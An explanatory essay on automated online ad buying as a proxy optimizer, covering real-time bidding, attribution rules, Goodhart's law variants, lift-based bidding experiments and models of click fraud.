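# What two decades of automated ad optimization reveal about deployed proxy optimizers

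## How automated ad buying works and what it maximises

In automated ad buying, software decides which advertisement a person sees on a web page, in an app or next to search results, and how much the advertiser pays to show it. Most online advertising now works this way. The advertiser gives the software a budget and a goal, and the software bids for ad spaces one at a time, in auctions that last a fraction of a second.

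An advertiser wants profit that it would not have earned without the ads. Ad-buying software cannot observe that profit directly, so it relies on records of ads loading, people clicking on them and purchases that follow. A measurable quantity used in place of the real goal is a proxy, and a deployed system that automatically increases a proxy (or lowers its cost) is a proxy optimizer. Advertisers have spent money through proxy optimizers since the 2000s, long enough for economists and prosecutors to have examined what happens when the proxy diverges from the goal.

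### One impression, from page load to sale

Suppose somebody puts a $150 pair of shoes in an online shop's cart and leaves without paying. The next day they open a news site, which has one impression (a single showing of an ad) to sell. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017) lists the steps that follow, which usually take less than a tenth of a second.

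The news site (the publisher) sends an ad request to a supply-side platform, software that sells space for many publishers. The supply-side platform forwards it to an ad exchange, the marketplace that holds the auction. The exchange sends a bid request to demand-side platforms (DSPs), software that bids for advertisers. The bid request lists the page address, the hour, the city, the browser and an identifier for the person. The DSP checks the identifier against its own records, or against data it buys from a data exchange, and finds a record of the abandoned shoes. It predicts how likely this person is to click on the shop's ad and then to buy, and returns a bid. The exchange picks a winner, and the shoe ad travels back along the same path onto the page. Later a tracking tag reports whether the person clicked and whether the shop made a sale. If there was a sale, an attribution rule credits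 it to one or more ads. The trade calls this procedure real-time bidding.

Several companies take a share of the money along the way.

| Party | What it does | Where its income comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Pays for the ads | Sales to customers |
| Agency | Plans and runs campaigns for the advertiser | Fees, often a percentage of ad spending |
| DSP | Bids for the advertiser | Usually a percentage of the spending that passes through it |
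| Exchange and supply-side platform | Hold the auction and sell the publisher's space | A cut of each sale |
| Publisher | Owns the page or app | What remains of the winning price |
| Platform, such as Google or Meta | Owns ad space, runs the auction for it and often bids for the advertiser as well | The price of each click or impression |
| Verification company | Checks for bots, for ads nobody could see and for unsuitable pages | Usually a fee per thousand impressions measured |

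Everyone in the table except the advertiser tends to earn more as ad spending rises, even if the ads don't work, until the advertiser notices that they don't and leaves. Google fills most of these roles on its own search pages, as Meta does on Facebook.

### How the software works out a bid

A conversion is the action an advertiser wants from a person, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app install. The basic bid is the value of a conversion multiplied by the predicted probability that this impression leads to one:

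bid = value per conversion × P(click) × P(conversion after a click)

Say the shop earns $30 on a pair of shoes, and the DSP predicts a 1% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a purchase after a click. The bid is $30 × 0.01 × 0.04, or 1.2 cents. Traders quote prices per thousand impressions, so this is a bid of $12. Wang and colleagues give an example of a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A $12 bidder faces rivals at $10, $8 and $6. With the same bid, the shop would win and pay $10 per thousand, or one cent for this impression. Under that rule, an advertiser in a single auction does best by bidding exactly what the impression is worth to it.

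The second-price rule has since become less common. Google's ad exchange switched in 2019 to first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers. In a first-price auction, the software also has to estimate how far below the true value it can bid and still win.

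Few advertisers now state the value of each click or conversion and leave it there. Most give the software a budget and a limit on cost. A target CPA (cost per acquisition) is an instruction to hold the cost per conversion at a set level, and a target ROAS (return on ad spend) does the same for credited revenue per dollar spent. Aggarwal and colleagues write the automated bidder's problem like this, where v is the predicted value of an impression, p its price, x is 1 if the bidder wins it and 0 if not, B is the budget and τ the required return:

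maximise Σ v·x, subject to Σ p·x ≤ B and Σ v·x ≥ τ · Σ p·x

The software maximises total value rather than profit, and spending matters only through the two limits, the budget and the target return. For example, the shop keeps half of its revenue as margin, so it breaks even at a return of 200% and sets that as its target. Its budget is $300, and three batches of impressions are for sale at $100 each. Batch A brings $500 of credited revenue, batch B $250 and batch C $80. The software buys all three, because $830 of revenue on $300 of spending is a return of 277%, well above the target. But batch C earns the shop only $40 of margin for its $100, which reduces the shop's profit from $175 to $115.

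The best solution to this problem in a second-price auction is to bid the same multiple of predicted value every time. The software cannot work out the right multiple in advance, so it starts with an estimate from past data and corrects it as results come in, for instance by bidding less when it has spent too fast for the budget. When only the return limit applies, the multiple always exceeds 1/τ. At a target of 200%, for example, the software will sometimes pay more than 50 cents for a dollar of credited revenue, because cheaper purchases keep the average return from falling below the target.

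The return limit also affects how much the platform earns. When this limit is the one that binds, total spending equals total credited value divided by τ. At a 200% target, each additional dollar of credited revenue lets the software spend another 50 cents, whether or not the ad contributed to the sale.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) offers several reasons why advertisers accept an objective that leaves out profit. Firms tend to fix an advertising budget first and then ask for as much as it will buy. They can check whether the software met its target from delivered results alone, without having to estimate what would have happened otherwise. And the true economic value of an ad is hard to quantify "beyond crude proxy measures". However, advertisers do need that estimate to judge whether the ads were profitable.

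The platform usually supplies the predicted values. Liu, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, treat as standard the assumption that the platform can accurately predict each impression's value to each buyer, while buyers report only their budgets and return targets. Han, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*, object that these predictions are noisy and that feedback arrives late. They build a bidder that allows for the noise, and it did better than existing methods on data from Alibaba and from an e-commerce platform. The "true value" in their model is still an outcome that the platform records after the auction, so even a perfect prediction of it would be a prediction of a proxy.

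All of this is theory about published designs, and the platforms keep the details of their working bidders secret. Even in theory, such markets may not settle down. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that automated bidders competing under return limits can behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny change at the start grows until long-term prediction is impossible. In one version of the model, this can happen with only two bidders and two items if the bidders adjust in large enough steps.

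### What each proxy leaves out

Between the moment an ad loads and the profit it causes lie several quantities that advertisers have used as targets.

An **impression** is the easiest event to count. A server can log one when the ad loads at the bottom of a page and nobody scrolls down to it, or when a program loads the page instead of a person. Views and clicks that don't come from a person with real interest are called invalid traffic.

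A **viewable impression** is an impression in which the ad had a chance to be seen. The standard is set by the Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body that accredits audience measurement. MRC (2015) counts a display ad as viewable when at least 50% of its pixels are on the visible part of the page, in the browser tab in use, for at least one continuous second after the ad has rendered. Video needs 50% of pixels for two continuous seconds. IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) restates the video threshold, and Cynopsis' *MRC finalizes mobile viewability guidelines* gives the same figures for phones. The MRC's stricter standard for measuring audiences requires 100% of pixels for two seconds, confirmation that a user is present, and filters for the better-disguised kinds of invalid traffic.

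These are minimum thresholds. Half an ad can be on screen for one second without anyone looking at it. The MRC allowed trading on viewability from March 2014, and AdExchanger's *Defining viewability* reports that buyers had increasingly misread the measure as a sign of quality since then, even though the opportunity to be seen "can't tell you if an ad worked or not".

A **click** at least requires a response from a person or a bot. Click counts miss people who notice an ad and buy a week later without clicking, and they include accidental taps on small screens. The people who tend to click on ads are also not necessarily the people who buy.

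A **credited conversion** is a sale that an attribution rule credits to one or more of the ads that came before it. Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer saw or clicked before the sale. The version that counts only clicks is called last-click attribution. Other rules split the credit among several ads. All of these rules assign credit only after a sale has happened, and none of them identifies sales that would have happened without any ad.

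The **incremental effect** of an ad is the number of conversions it caused. Many writers call it lift or incrementality. Suppose an advertiser spends $200 to reach 1,000 people, and 20 of them buy shoes at a margin of $30 each. In a matching group of 1,000 people who did not see the ad, 15 buy shoes. The attribution report shows 20 conversions, $600 of margin and a profit of $400. The ad caused five of those sales, worth $150 of margin, so the campaign lost $50.

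No one can observe an ad's incremental effect on a single shopper, because that shopper either saw the ad or did not. Measuring the effect requires comparing groups, most reliably through a holdout test, a randomised experiment that withholds the ad from some people or places. Such tests are slow and need large samples, while a bidder has to price each impression in milliseconds. This largely explains why the industry's automated systems came to rely on the credited conversion.

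### From keyword auctions to campaigns that run themselves

The first banner ad, for the telephone company AT&T, ran on the website HotWired on 27 October 1994. Auctions came to online advertising through search. Goto.com was founded in 1998 to sell places in search results by keyword, and Google's AdWords adopted a form of second-price auction in February 2002. Wang and colleagues report that Google began to factor ad quality into its auction that May, so that a relevant ad could beat one with a higher bid. Around 2005, the first ad exchanges extended auctions to display ads, selling one impression at a time.

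In the early keyword auctions, advertisers entered bids by hand. The first automated bidding software spread a daily budget to get the most clicks. Later, target CPA (cost per acquisition) changed the objective from clicks to conversions, and target ROAS (return on ad spend) changed it to the credited value of conversions. Each objective was closer than the last to the advertiser's goal of incremental profit, but none of these products maximised incremental profit itself.

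Meanwhile, tracking became harder. The system that Wang and colleagues described in 2017 recognised people mainly by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, which removed most of the device identifiers Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase. Luis Rijo, who runs the trade publication PPC Land, argues in *Explaining Advantage+* (2026) that Meta built its automated suite because of this loss. He says Meta had to model the missing links between ads and sales, which took more data than any single advertiser had. Some of the credited conversions a platform now reports are therefore estimates.

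Google's Performance Max, open to all advertisers since November 2021, and Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns, launched in August 2022, automated most of what remained. In a Performance Max campaign, the advertiser supplies a budget, a conversion goal, pictures and text, and hints about likely customers. Google's software chooses among Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other services, assembles the ad and sets the bid. If the advertiser provides no video, the software makes one. According to *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser has only two bidding strategies to choose from, one for the most conversions and one for the most conversion value, each with an optional target. Meta's software treats the audience an advertiser enters as a suggestion, with location and minimum age as the main firm limits. A campaign counts as Advantage+ only if the advertiser lets the software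 control budget, audience and placement. If the advertiser takes back control of any one of these, for instance by excluding a single placement, the whole campaign leaves the automated tier.

When Meta announced the shopping campaigns, it reported a 12% lower cost per purchase across 15 tests against advertisers' usual campaigns. Cost per purchase is itself a proxy, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the purchases the ads caused.

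During 2026 both companies took away more of the manual settings. In June, Meta announced an "end-to-end" set of AI tools that require only context and guidance from advertisers (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In August it told advertisers that it would remove the option to exclude placements or whole apps, but gave no date (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*). Google scheduled older Search campaign features to move automatically to AI Max from September, with dynamic search ads to follow in 2027 (Adegbola, 2026, *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*). AI Max matches ads to searches, writes headlines and descriptions, and picks the page a click leads to. Since October, however, Google's reports have shown for each search term whether the automation or the advertiser supplied each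 of these elements (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns*). Agencies complain that Meta's Advantage+ adds AI images and translations they never opted into, and under terms that took effect on 30 October, Meta holds the advertiser solely responsible for such edits (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*).

On 17 August 2026 Google changed the objective for campaigns limited by their budgets, and it now steers them toward their stated targets. In Google's example, a campaign with a $10 target CPA that had been getting conversions for $5 will move toward $10, and one with a 200% target ROAS that had been returning 400% will move toward 200%. In the textbook problem the target is a limit, so a bidder that finds conversions at $5 keeps buying them. A $1,000 budget buys 200 conversions at $5 each but only 100 at $10. The adjustment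 is also one-sided. Google's liaison for ads products said it would not help a campaign that was paying $125 against a $100 target. This account comes from Rijo (2026), *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, a polemical piece, and Rijo concedes that nobody in an October dispute over the change posted any data. An advertiser that notices the change can also protect itself by lowering its target to $5.

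### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, all of which occur in advertising, often together.

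In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This happens whenever a bidder wins impressions because its prediction was too optimistic. Suppose conversion rates in some group of impressions average 0.04%, and the true rates and prediction errors follow bell curves of equal width. An impression with a raw prediction of 0.06% then has an expected true rate of 0.05%, and a bidder that relies on the raw prediction offers a fifth too much. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, rates this as the easiest variant to beat, since a buyer can discount high predictions in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because discounting corrects the estimate, but some of the chosen impressions will still have lower true rates than estimated.

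The severity of the problem depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large true values, then among the top scores a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal. This could easily happen in a list of websites ranked by click rate, where bots or badly placed buttons may put a few sites at the top with highly inflated rates.

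In the *extremal* case, a proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among normal news pages, a site where more ads are viewable is probably a better place to advertise. But a buyer who insists on the highest viewability may end up advertising on made-for-advertising sites, which fill the screen with ads and offer little else.

In the *causal* case, someone intervenes on a measure that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. People with shoes in their cart see more shoe ads and buy more shoes than others, because their intention to buy leads to both. An advertiser who shows them even more ads will get more sales credited to those ads, but may sell no more shoes than before.

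In the *adversarial* case, another party with its own aims acts on the measure. For example, a publisher that earns money per click can use programs to click on the ads. The advertiser created that incentive by agreeing to pay for clicks. In a well-known but perhaps untrue story, colonial officials created a similar incentive when they paid for dead cobras and people began farming them.

### The algorithm, the firm and the outsider

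Manheim and Garrabrant sort cases by mechanism, but who exploits the proxy matters just as much for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. In advertising, there are three candidates.

A bidding algorithm that earns credit for sales will learn to find people who were going to buy anyway, because their predicted conversion rates are high. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the engineers may not notice because every number they watch improves. They can detect the problem only by comparing the proxy with the goal, usually through an experiment.

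Once the firm that runs the algorithm learns of the gap, it can fix the objective, tell its customers, or keep quiet and take the revenue. The firm also chooses the defaults, the attribution rule and the reports that advertisers see. An experiment can show that a measure overstates how well the firm's product works, but establishing what the firm knew requires internal documents or testimony.

Outsiders can fake the signal by using bots to load pages, click on ads and fill in forms, then collect the publisher's share or a commission. This is fraud in the ordinary sense, and investigators can trace it through servers and bank accounts. Because the bots' clicks produce the same records as clicks from keen readers, a bidder that maximises clicks will also raise its bids on sites full of bots.

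## Models of a bidder paid for credited sales

Economists and engineers have used theoretical models to explain why a bidder paid for credited conversions buys ads for people who were going to buy anyway, even if all its predictions are correct. Some of these models also cover how publishers and search engines adapt to the way advertisers pay them.

### Why the bidder picks the wrong person

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2016), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, start with a DSP that works for one advertiser. The advertiser pays the DSP $100 for each credited conversion. The DSP pays for the ad space itself, whether or not a conversion follows. Two people, a and b, come up for auction, and a rival bids $3.50 for each of them. (The prices are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

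| | Person a | Person b |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of converting with the ad | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of converting without it | 3% | 0.1% |
| Incremental effect of the ad | 1 point | 1.9 points |
| Bid based on conversion rate | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Bid based on incremental effect | $2.00 | $3.80 |

The usual bid is $100 times the chance of converting with the ad. With that bid, the DSP wins person a and loses person b, and the advertiser can expect 0.04 conversions from a and 0.001 from b, or 0.041 in total. If the DSP instead bids in proportion to the ad's incremental effect, it wins b and loses a. The advertiser can then expect 0.03 conversions from a, who sees no ad, and 0.02 from b, for a total of 0.05, which is 22% more.

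The DSP pays $3.50 for the ad space in both cases. It expects $4 from the advertiser when it wins a, for a profit of 50 cents, but only $2 when it wins b, for a loss of $1.50. Each additional conversion costs the advertiser $400 if the ad is shown to a ($4 for 0.01 of a conversion) and about $105 if it is shown to b. So the DSP loses money if it chooses b, which is better for its client.

Xu and colleagues generalise the example in two theorems. Two DSPs bid for the same advertiser in second-price auctions, with no other bidders, and each ad request comes from a different person. Under last-touch attribution, a DSP gets full credit for every conversion by a person it showed the ad to. One DSP bids α·p, where p is the person's conversion rate with the ad. The other bids β·Δp, where Δp is the ad's incremental effect on that person. The multipliers α and β are set so that both DSPs receive credit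 for the same number of conversions. Under these assumptions:

- **Theorem 1.** The DSP that bids on incremental effect brings the advertiser more conversions in total.
- **Theorem 2.** The same DSP pays more for ad space per credited conversion.

The proof is short. Call the people won by the conversion-rate bidder J and those won by the incremental-effect bidder K. Everyone in K has Δp > (α/β)·p, because otherwise the other DSP would have outbid, and everyone in J has Δp < (α/β)·p. Equal credit means that p adds up to the same total over both groups. Therefore:

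Σ Δp over K > (α/β) · Σ p over K = (α/β) · Σ p over J > Σ Δp over J

The left end is the number of conversions the incremental-effect bidder causes, and the right end is the number caused by the conversion-rate bidder. Theorem 2 follows from the auction rule that each winner pays the loser's bid. The incremental-effect bidder pays α·p for each person it wins, or exactly α per credited conversion. The conversion-rate bidder pays β·Δp for each person it wins, which is always less than α·p.

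Both DSPs in the model know p and Δp exactly, which no real bidder does. The theorems also don't establish how large the difference is. If an ad raised everyone's conversion rate by the same fraction, both DSPs would rank people in the same order, and the usual bid would pick the right people (though the advertiser might still overpay for them). The damage depends on how much the ratio Δp/p varies from person to person. It is 25% for a and 95% for b, but Xu and colleagues made those numbers up, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured in experiments.

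### Two tests with real campaigns

Xu and colleagues ran one such experiment on Yahoo's DSP. They split users at random into three equal groups. In one group the bidder always bid zero, so nobody saw the ads. In the second it based its bids on conversion rate, and in the third on incremental effect. Each of the five advertisers gave the two active bidders equal budgets. The campaigns ran for a week, and the researchers counted conversions for three weeks from the start.

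To estimate the incremental effect, they trained a model on random moments in the histories of all users, including people who had never seen the ad. This was necessary because over 90% of reported conversions usually came from people the DSP had not shown the advertiser's ads to. The model then predicted each person's conversion rate with and without an additional ad, and the difference was the estimated effect.

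| Advertiser | Conversions with no ads | Conversion-rate bidder | Incremental-effect bidder | Conversions credited to each bidder | Extra ad-space cost of incremental-effect bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 714 (+72) | 826 (+184) | 50 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 823 | 896 (+73) | 980 (+157) | 80 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 1,477 (+39) | 1,509 (+71) | 240 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,892 | 2,016 (+124) | 2,471 (+579) | 200 | 3.1% |
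| 5 | 5,610 | 6,708 (+1,098) | 8,291 (+2,681) | 500 | 21.8% |

All five advertisers got more conversions from the incremental-effect bidder. Over the whole test it added 3,672 conversions, against 1,406 for the conversion-rate bidder. Both bidders were credited with the same number of conversions, because the advertisers paid a fixed price per credited conversion and both bidders used up equal budgets. An advertiser that looked only at its attribution report would therefore have seen no difference. The DSP would have seen that the incremental-effect bidder spent about 9% more on ad space for the same income.

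The number of credited conversions was also a poor measure of how many the ads caused, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The conversion-rate bidder was credited with 240 of advertiser 3's conversions but added only 39. For advertiser 5, it was credited with 500 but added 1,098, perhaps because some people converted too late for the DSP to be credited.

Xu and colleagues give no error bars. If conversions are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two bidders is about 55 conversions for advertiser 3, where the gap was only 32, and about 43 for advertiser 2, where the gap was 84. On the same assumption, the gaps for advertisers 1, 4 and 5 are too large to be chance. The test is also a decade old and covers five campaigns that the company selected.

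The incremental-effect bidder paid 3% to 17% less per impression than the conversion-rate bidder because it often bid on people whom other advertisers were not targeting. But it needed more impressions to earn the same credit, so its total cost was still higher.

Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022), in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, tried to remove two obstacles to using this kind of bidder commercially: the DSP's loss of profit and bias in the training data. The data were biased because past bidders had chosen who saw the ads, so people with many ad views differed from people with none in other ways too. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to records of people who had been unlikely to see as many ads as they did. The DSP earned a fixed fee per click, so to protect its income they multiplied the estimated incremental effect by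 the predicted chance of a click. The bidder therefore favoured people who were likely to both click and change their behaviour.

The researchers tested the incremental-effect bidder at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, for a week from 29 September 2020. The client was a department store company that wanted more visits to its shops, which the researchers measured from phone location data. They split users into five groups of about 267,000. One group saw no ads, one was assigned to CyberAgent's standard bidder, and three were assigned to versions of the incremental-effect bidder.

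Visits per person were 0.4% higher under the standard bidder than in the group that saw no ads, and 1.5% to 1.8% higher under the three new bidders. The standard errors were about 1.6 percentage points, so the ads may have had no effect under any of the bidders. Moriwaki and colleagues report that the new bidders cut the cost per incremental visit by about 98%. Most of that reduction comes from the test's design, which gave each new bidder a tenth of the standard bidder's budget. This would cut the cost by 90% if the number of incremental visits stayed the same. The rest comes from the new bidders' larger measured increases in visits, which may be noise.

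The results were encouraging for the DSP. The two versions with corrected training data spent 41% and 45% less on ad space, as a share of income, than the standard bidder. Their small budgets may have helped here too, since a bidder with little to spend can wait for cheap impressions. The test suggests that a DSP can account for incremental effects without losing money, but it doesn't establish that the advertiser gained.

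### Paying for conversions that the ad caused

A profit-maximising DSP bids the payment per conversion times the conversion rate times the probability that it will get the credit. Xu and colleagues prove that this bid matches the incremental-effect bid only if credit is proportional to Δp/p, the share of a person's conversion probability that the ad is responsible for. In the two-person example, the advertiser could offer $200 per incremental conversion instead of $100 per credited one. The DSP would then bid $2 for a and $3.80 for b, win b for $3.50, and expect a profit of 30 cents. The advertiser would pay half as much per incremental conversion as it did when the DSP chose a.

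Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, reach the same rule from the advertiser's side. They worked at Netflix, which wanted to value its own ads and had no interest in inflating the credit. In their simplest model, a person who sees x ads is expected to make α + βx conversions, where α is the baseline without ads and β is the effect of each ad. If each ad costs c, they define:

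cost per incremental action = c / β

An ad is worth buying if its cost per incremental conversion is below the gross profit on a conversion. The ordinary cost per conversion divides the same spending by all conversions, including those that would have happened without the ad. The shoe shop paid $10 per credited sale, but its ads caused only five of the 20, so each incremental sale cost $40, more than the $30 margin.

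The baseline α doesn't appear in the buying rule. Lewis and Wong point out that 1,000 additional conversions are worth the same to an advertiser whether it started with 1,000 or 10,000, although they would be reported as a 100% increase in the first case and a 10% increase in the second. They recommend that advertisers report the number of incremental conversions and the cost of each instead of percentage increases.

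β is hard to estimate because advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers, so comparing people who saw the ads with people who didn't is usually misleading. Lewis and Wong propose that the bidder randomise some of its own bids. The randomisation affects purchases only by changing who sees an ad, so the resulting difference in purchases must come from the ads. The bidder can then keep refining its estimate of β while it buys ads. However, their system has to handle over ten billion auctions a day and return each bid in under ten milliseconds, and the effects to be measured tend to be small and noisy.

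Lewis and Wong say that most advertisers rely instead on standard tools, which "optimize for the 'wrong' metric". They concede that these tools work quite well for some advertisers and fail mainly for large brands, and they mention eBay, where experiments revealed heavy spending on ads that did little. Meta and Amazon have since begun to correct some of their attribution with experimental data. Moriwaki and colleagues raise another problem with contracts based on incremental conversions. The payment would depend on an estimate, and the advertiser and the DSP may not agree on whose estimate to use.

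### Publishers that adapt to the payment rule

In the models above, only the bidder makes choices. Berman's *Beyond the Last Touch* (2015) lets publishers decide how many ads to show and finds two ways they can take advantage of an advertiser that pays for conversions.

One problem with paying commissions is free-riding. If an advertiser pays two publishers that reach the same people a commission each on every sale, each publisher earns money from sales that the other's ads produced. In a simple case of Berman's model, sales rise in proportion to the number of ads, each sale is worth 1, and showing q ads costs a publisher q²/2. If one company owned the advertiser and both publishers, each publisher would show one unit of ads. When the advertiser pays per impression, its most profitable price leads each publisher to show half a unit, and its profit is 0.5. When it pays commissions, it pays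 twice for every sale, so it offers each publisher only 25%. Each then shows a quarter of a unit, and the advertiser's profit falls to 0.25. Berman proves that payment per impression also beats plain commissions when additional ads have falling or rising returns.

Last-touch attribution changes this because only one publisher gets the commission. Publishers compete to show the last ad, so they show more ads. This can raise the advertiser's profit if publishers can't predict very well when somebody will buy. If they can, they compete too hard for the last position, and the arrangement may break down.

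The other strategy is to exploit the baseline, which is the people in the model who will buy whether or not they see an ad. A publisher may recognise them from their browsing, while the advertiser can't. The publisher can then show them ads and collect commissions on sales it did not cause. Berman told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that the competition for last-touch credit "creates a race to try and cheat the advertiser out of money".

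Berman's remedy is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It credits each publisher with its average contribution over all the orders in which the publishers could have joined the campaign. With two publishers, each one's credit is the average of what it adds when it advertises alone and what it adds when the other is already advertising. Because the formula subtracts sales that would have happened with no ads, it gives publishers less reason to target people who would buy anyway. In Berman's model, when some people would buy without ads, the advertiser earns more with the Shapley value than with last-touch attribution under a wide range of conditions.

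Berman looked for signs of this behaviour in a British car-rental campaign that reached over 13 million people. Some of them had visited the company's website without booking and later saw its ads elsewhere. Those who saw ads from two or more publishers booked at about the same rate as those who saw none. Berman's estimates suggested that a few publishers were effective and others were targeting people likely to book anyway. The advertiser moved its budget accordingly and substantially reduced its cost per acquisition. The campaign had no randomised control group, so the data are consistent with the theory but don't prove it.

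*Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) shows how the same thing can happen when the advertiser pays per impression and an algorithm sets its bids. The advertiser has a target CPA of $4 and bids $4 times the publisher's credited conversion rate in the previous period. The publisher's audience is split equally between two types of user. Type A users always convert, with or without the ad. Type B users convert half the time if they see the ad and never otherwise. Only the publisher can tell the two types apart.

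| Who sees the ad | Credited conversion rate | Advertiser's next bid | Conversions caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A only | 100% | $4 | None |
| Both types | 75% | $3 | Half of type B |
| Type B only | 50% | $2 | Half of type B |

The advertiser wants the publisher to show the ad only to type B, but the publisher may do better by showing it to type A, because that doubles the next bid. Every conversion in the report is still real. Huang proves that, in the long run, common attribution algorithms give publishers the same incentives as a contract that pays partly per impression and partly by credit, even when the advertiser never offers such a contract.

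Platforms may also misreport their part in a conversion. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) models platforms that report their own part to the advertiser, and proves that honest reporting isn't always a platform's best strategy under last-click attribution. Under the rule it proposes, each platform's credit depends only on what the other platforms report, so a platform gains nothing by lying about itself.

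### Why Berman and Huang recommend different rules

*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman 2018), a heavily revised version of the 2015 paper, again favours the Shapley value. If a second ad adds less than the first, last-touch attribution never earns the advertiser more than both the Shapley value and no attribution. Huang reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from simulations in which rules that credit a single publisher outperform both the Shapley value and a rule that credits each publisher with its estimated causal effect.

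| Rule | Simulated return on investment |
|---|---|
| Pay only when one publisher alone showed the ad and the person converted | 147% |
| First-touch attribution | 123% |
| Last-touch attribution | 121% |
| Shapley value, causal or equal credit | About 110% |
| Pay per impression | 109% |
| Pay every publisher per conversion | 105% |

The models differ in what attribution is for. In Berman's 2018 model, publishers hold auctions and the advertiser uses attribution to decide how much to bid at each, so the rule needs to measure each ad's effect well. For example, suppose one publisher's ad gives a 10% chance of a conversion, and a second publisher's ad raises it to 14%. People can convert right after either ad, so last-touch attribution credits 10 percentage points to the first publisher and 4 to the second. But without the first publisher, the second ad would have had the full 10% chance,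 and the advertiser would have lost only 4 points. Last-touch attribution therefore leads the advertiser to bid too much for the first ad. The Shapley value credits each publisher with 7 points, which overstates the first ad's effect by less. The choice of method has a modest effect on profit in this model, since all the methods reach more than 85% of the maximum even in the worst case.

In Huang's model, attribution is a way of paying publishers, who decide whether to show the ad to each person. Showing it costs the publisher what another advertiser would have paid for the space. Only the publisher knows that cost, but if it is high for one publisher, it tends to be high for others showing ads to the same person. If two publishers both show somebody the ad, the space was probably cheap for both, and the advertiser didn't need to offer much. The Shapley value pays both publishers, while last-touch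 attribution pays one. Huang's best rule pays neither and saves the money for people who cost more to reach.

This result depends on how publishers' costs are related. Huang notes that if a high cost at one publisher went with a low cost at another, the best rule could reverse completely and pay publishers only when all of them had shown the ad. Publishers' responses alone don't explain the disagreement, because publishers also respond in Berman's 2015 model, where the Shapley value often wins. Publishers in that model know who will buy anyway and the advertiser doesn't, whereas in Huang's main analysis their private information is the price of their own ad space.

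Huang took the numbers for the simulation from a week-long experiment with randomised bids, run in 2023 on two large publishers and covering 117,905 people who visited both. Costs were positively but not strongly correlated (0.24 on a logarithmic scale). The two publishers' ads also reinforced each other. Among people who visited publisher 1 first, 0.59% converted after seeing both ads, compared with 0.21% and 0.19% after seeing only one. Berman (2018) mainly analyses the opposite case, in which a second ad adds less than the first.

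Huang puts the gain from the best rule at 20% to 40% over standard methods. This is a relative gain in simulated returns, and no advertiser tried the rule in the experiment. The simulation also leaves out the problem in Huang's example with types A and B, where publishers target people who would have converted anyway. A conversion in the experiment meant a visit to the advertiser's website, because purchases were too rare to analyse, and none of the 5,740 people who saw neither ad visited it. The true rate for such people could still be as high as about 0.05%, but the simulation sets it to zero. It therefore can't show how much an advertiser loses to this targeting, or which rule would limit the loss best.

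### When a search engine gains from fake clicks

A search engine earns money from every fake click that it doesn't filter out. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that the market would correct for this by itself, because advertisers would notice the fake clicks and lower their bids. Wilbur and Zhu (2009), in *Click Fraud*, worked out when that is true.

In the model, two advertisers compete for one position in a second-price auction. If both know that 20% of clicks are fake, they bid 20% less. A search engine that would have sold 100 genuine clicks at $1 now sells 125 clicks, 25 of them fake, at 80 cents. It earns $100 either way, and the advertisers get the same number of genuine clicks for the same money, so Schmidt was right in this case.

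The result changes when advertisers don't know how much fraud to expect. Suppose clicks cost $1 each, and 100 genuine clicks may come with 25 fake ones. An advertiser that earns $1.10 per genuine click could pay $125 for clicks worth $110. To limit this risk, it sets a lower budget in advance and drops out when the budget is spent, so the search engine loses income. An advertiser that earns $5 per genuine click would lose much more by dropping out, so it keeps its budget high and pays for the fake clicks too. Wilbur and Zhu conclude that fraud tends to reduce a search engine's income when several advertisers value a keyword about equally, and can increase it when one values it far more than the rest.

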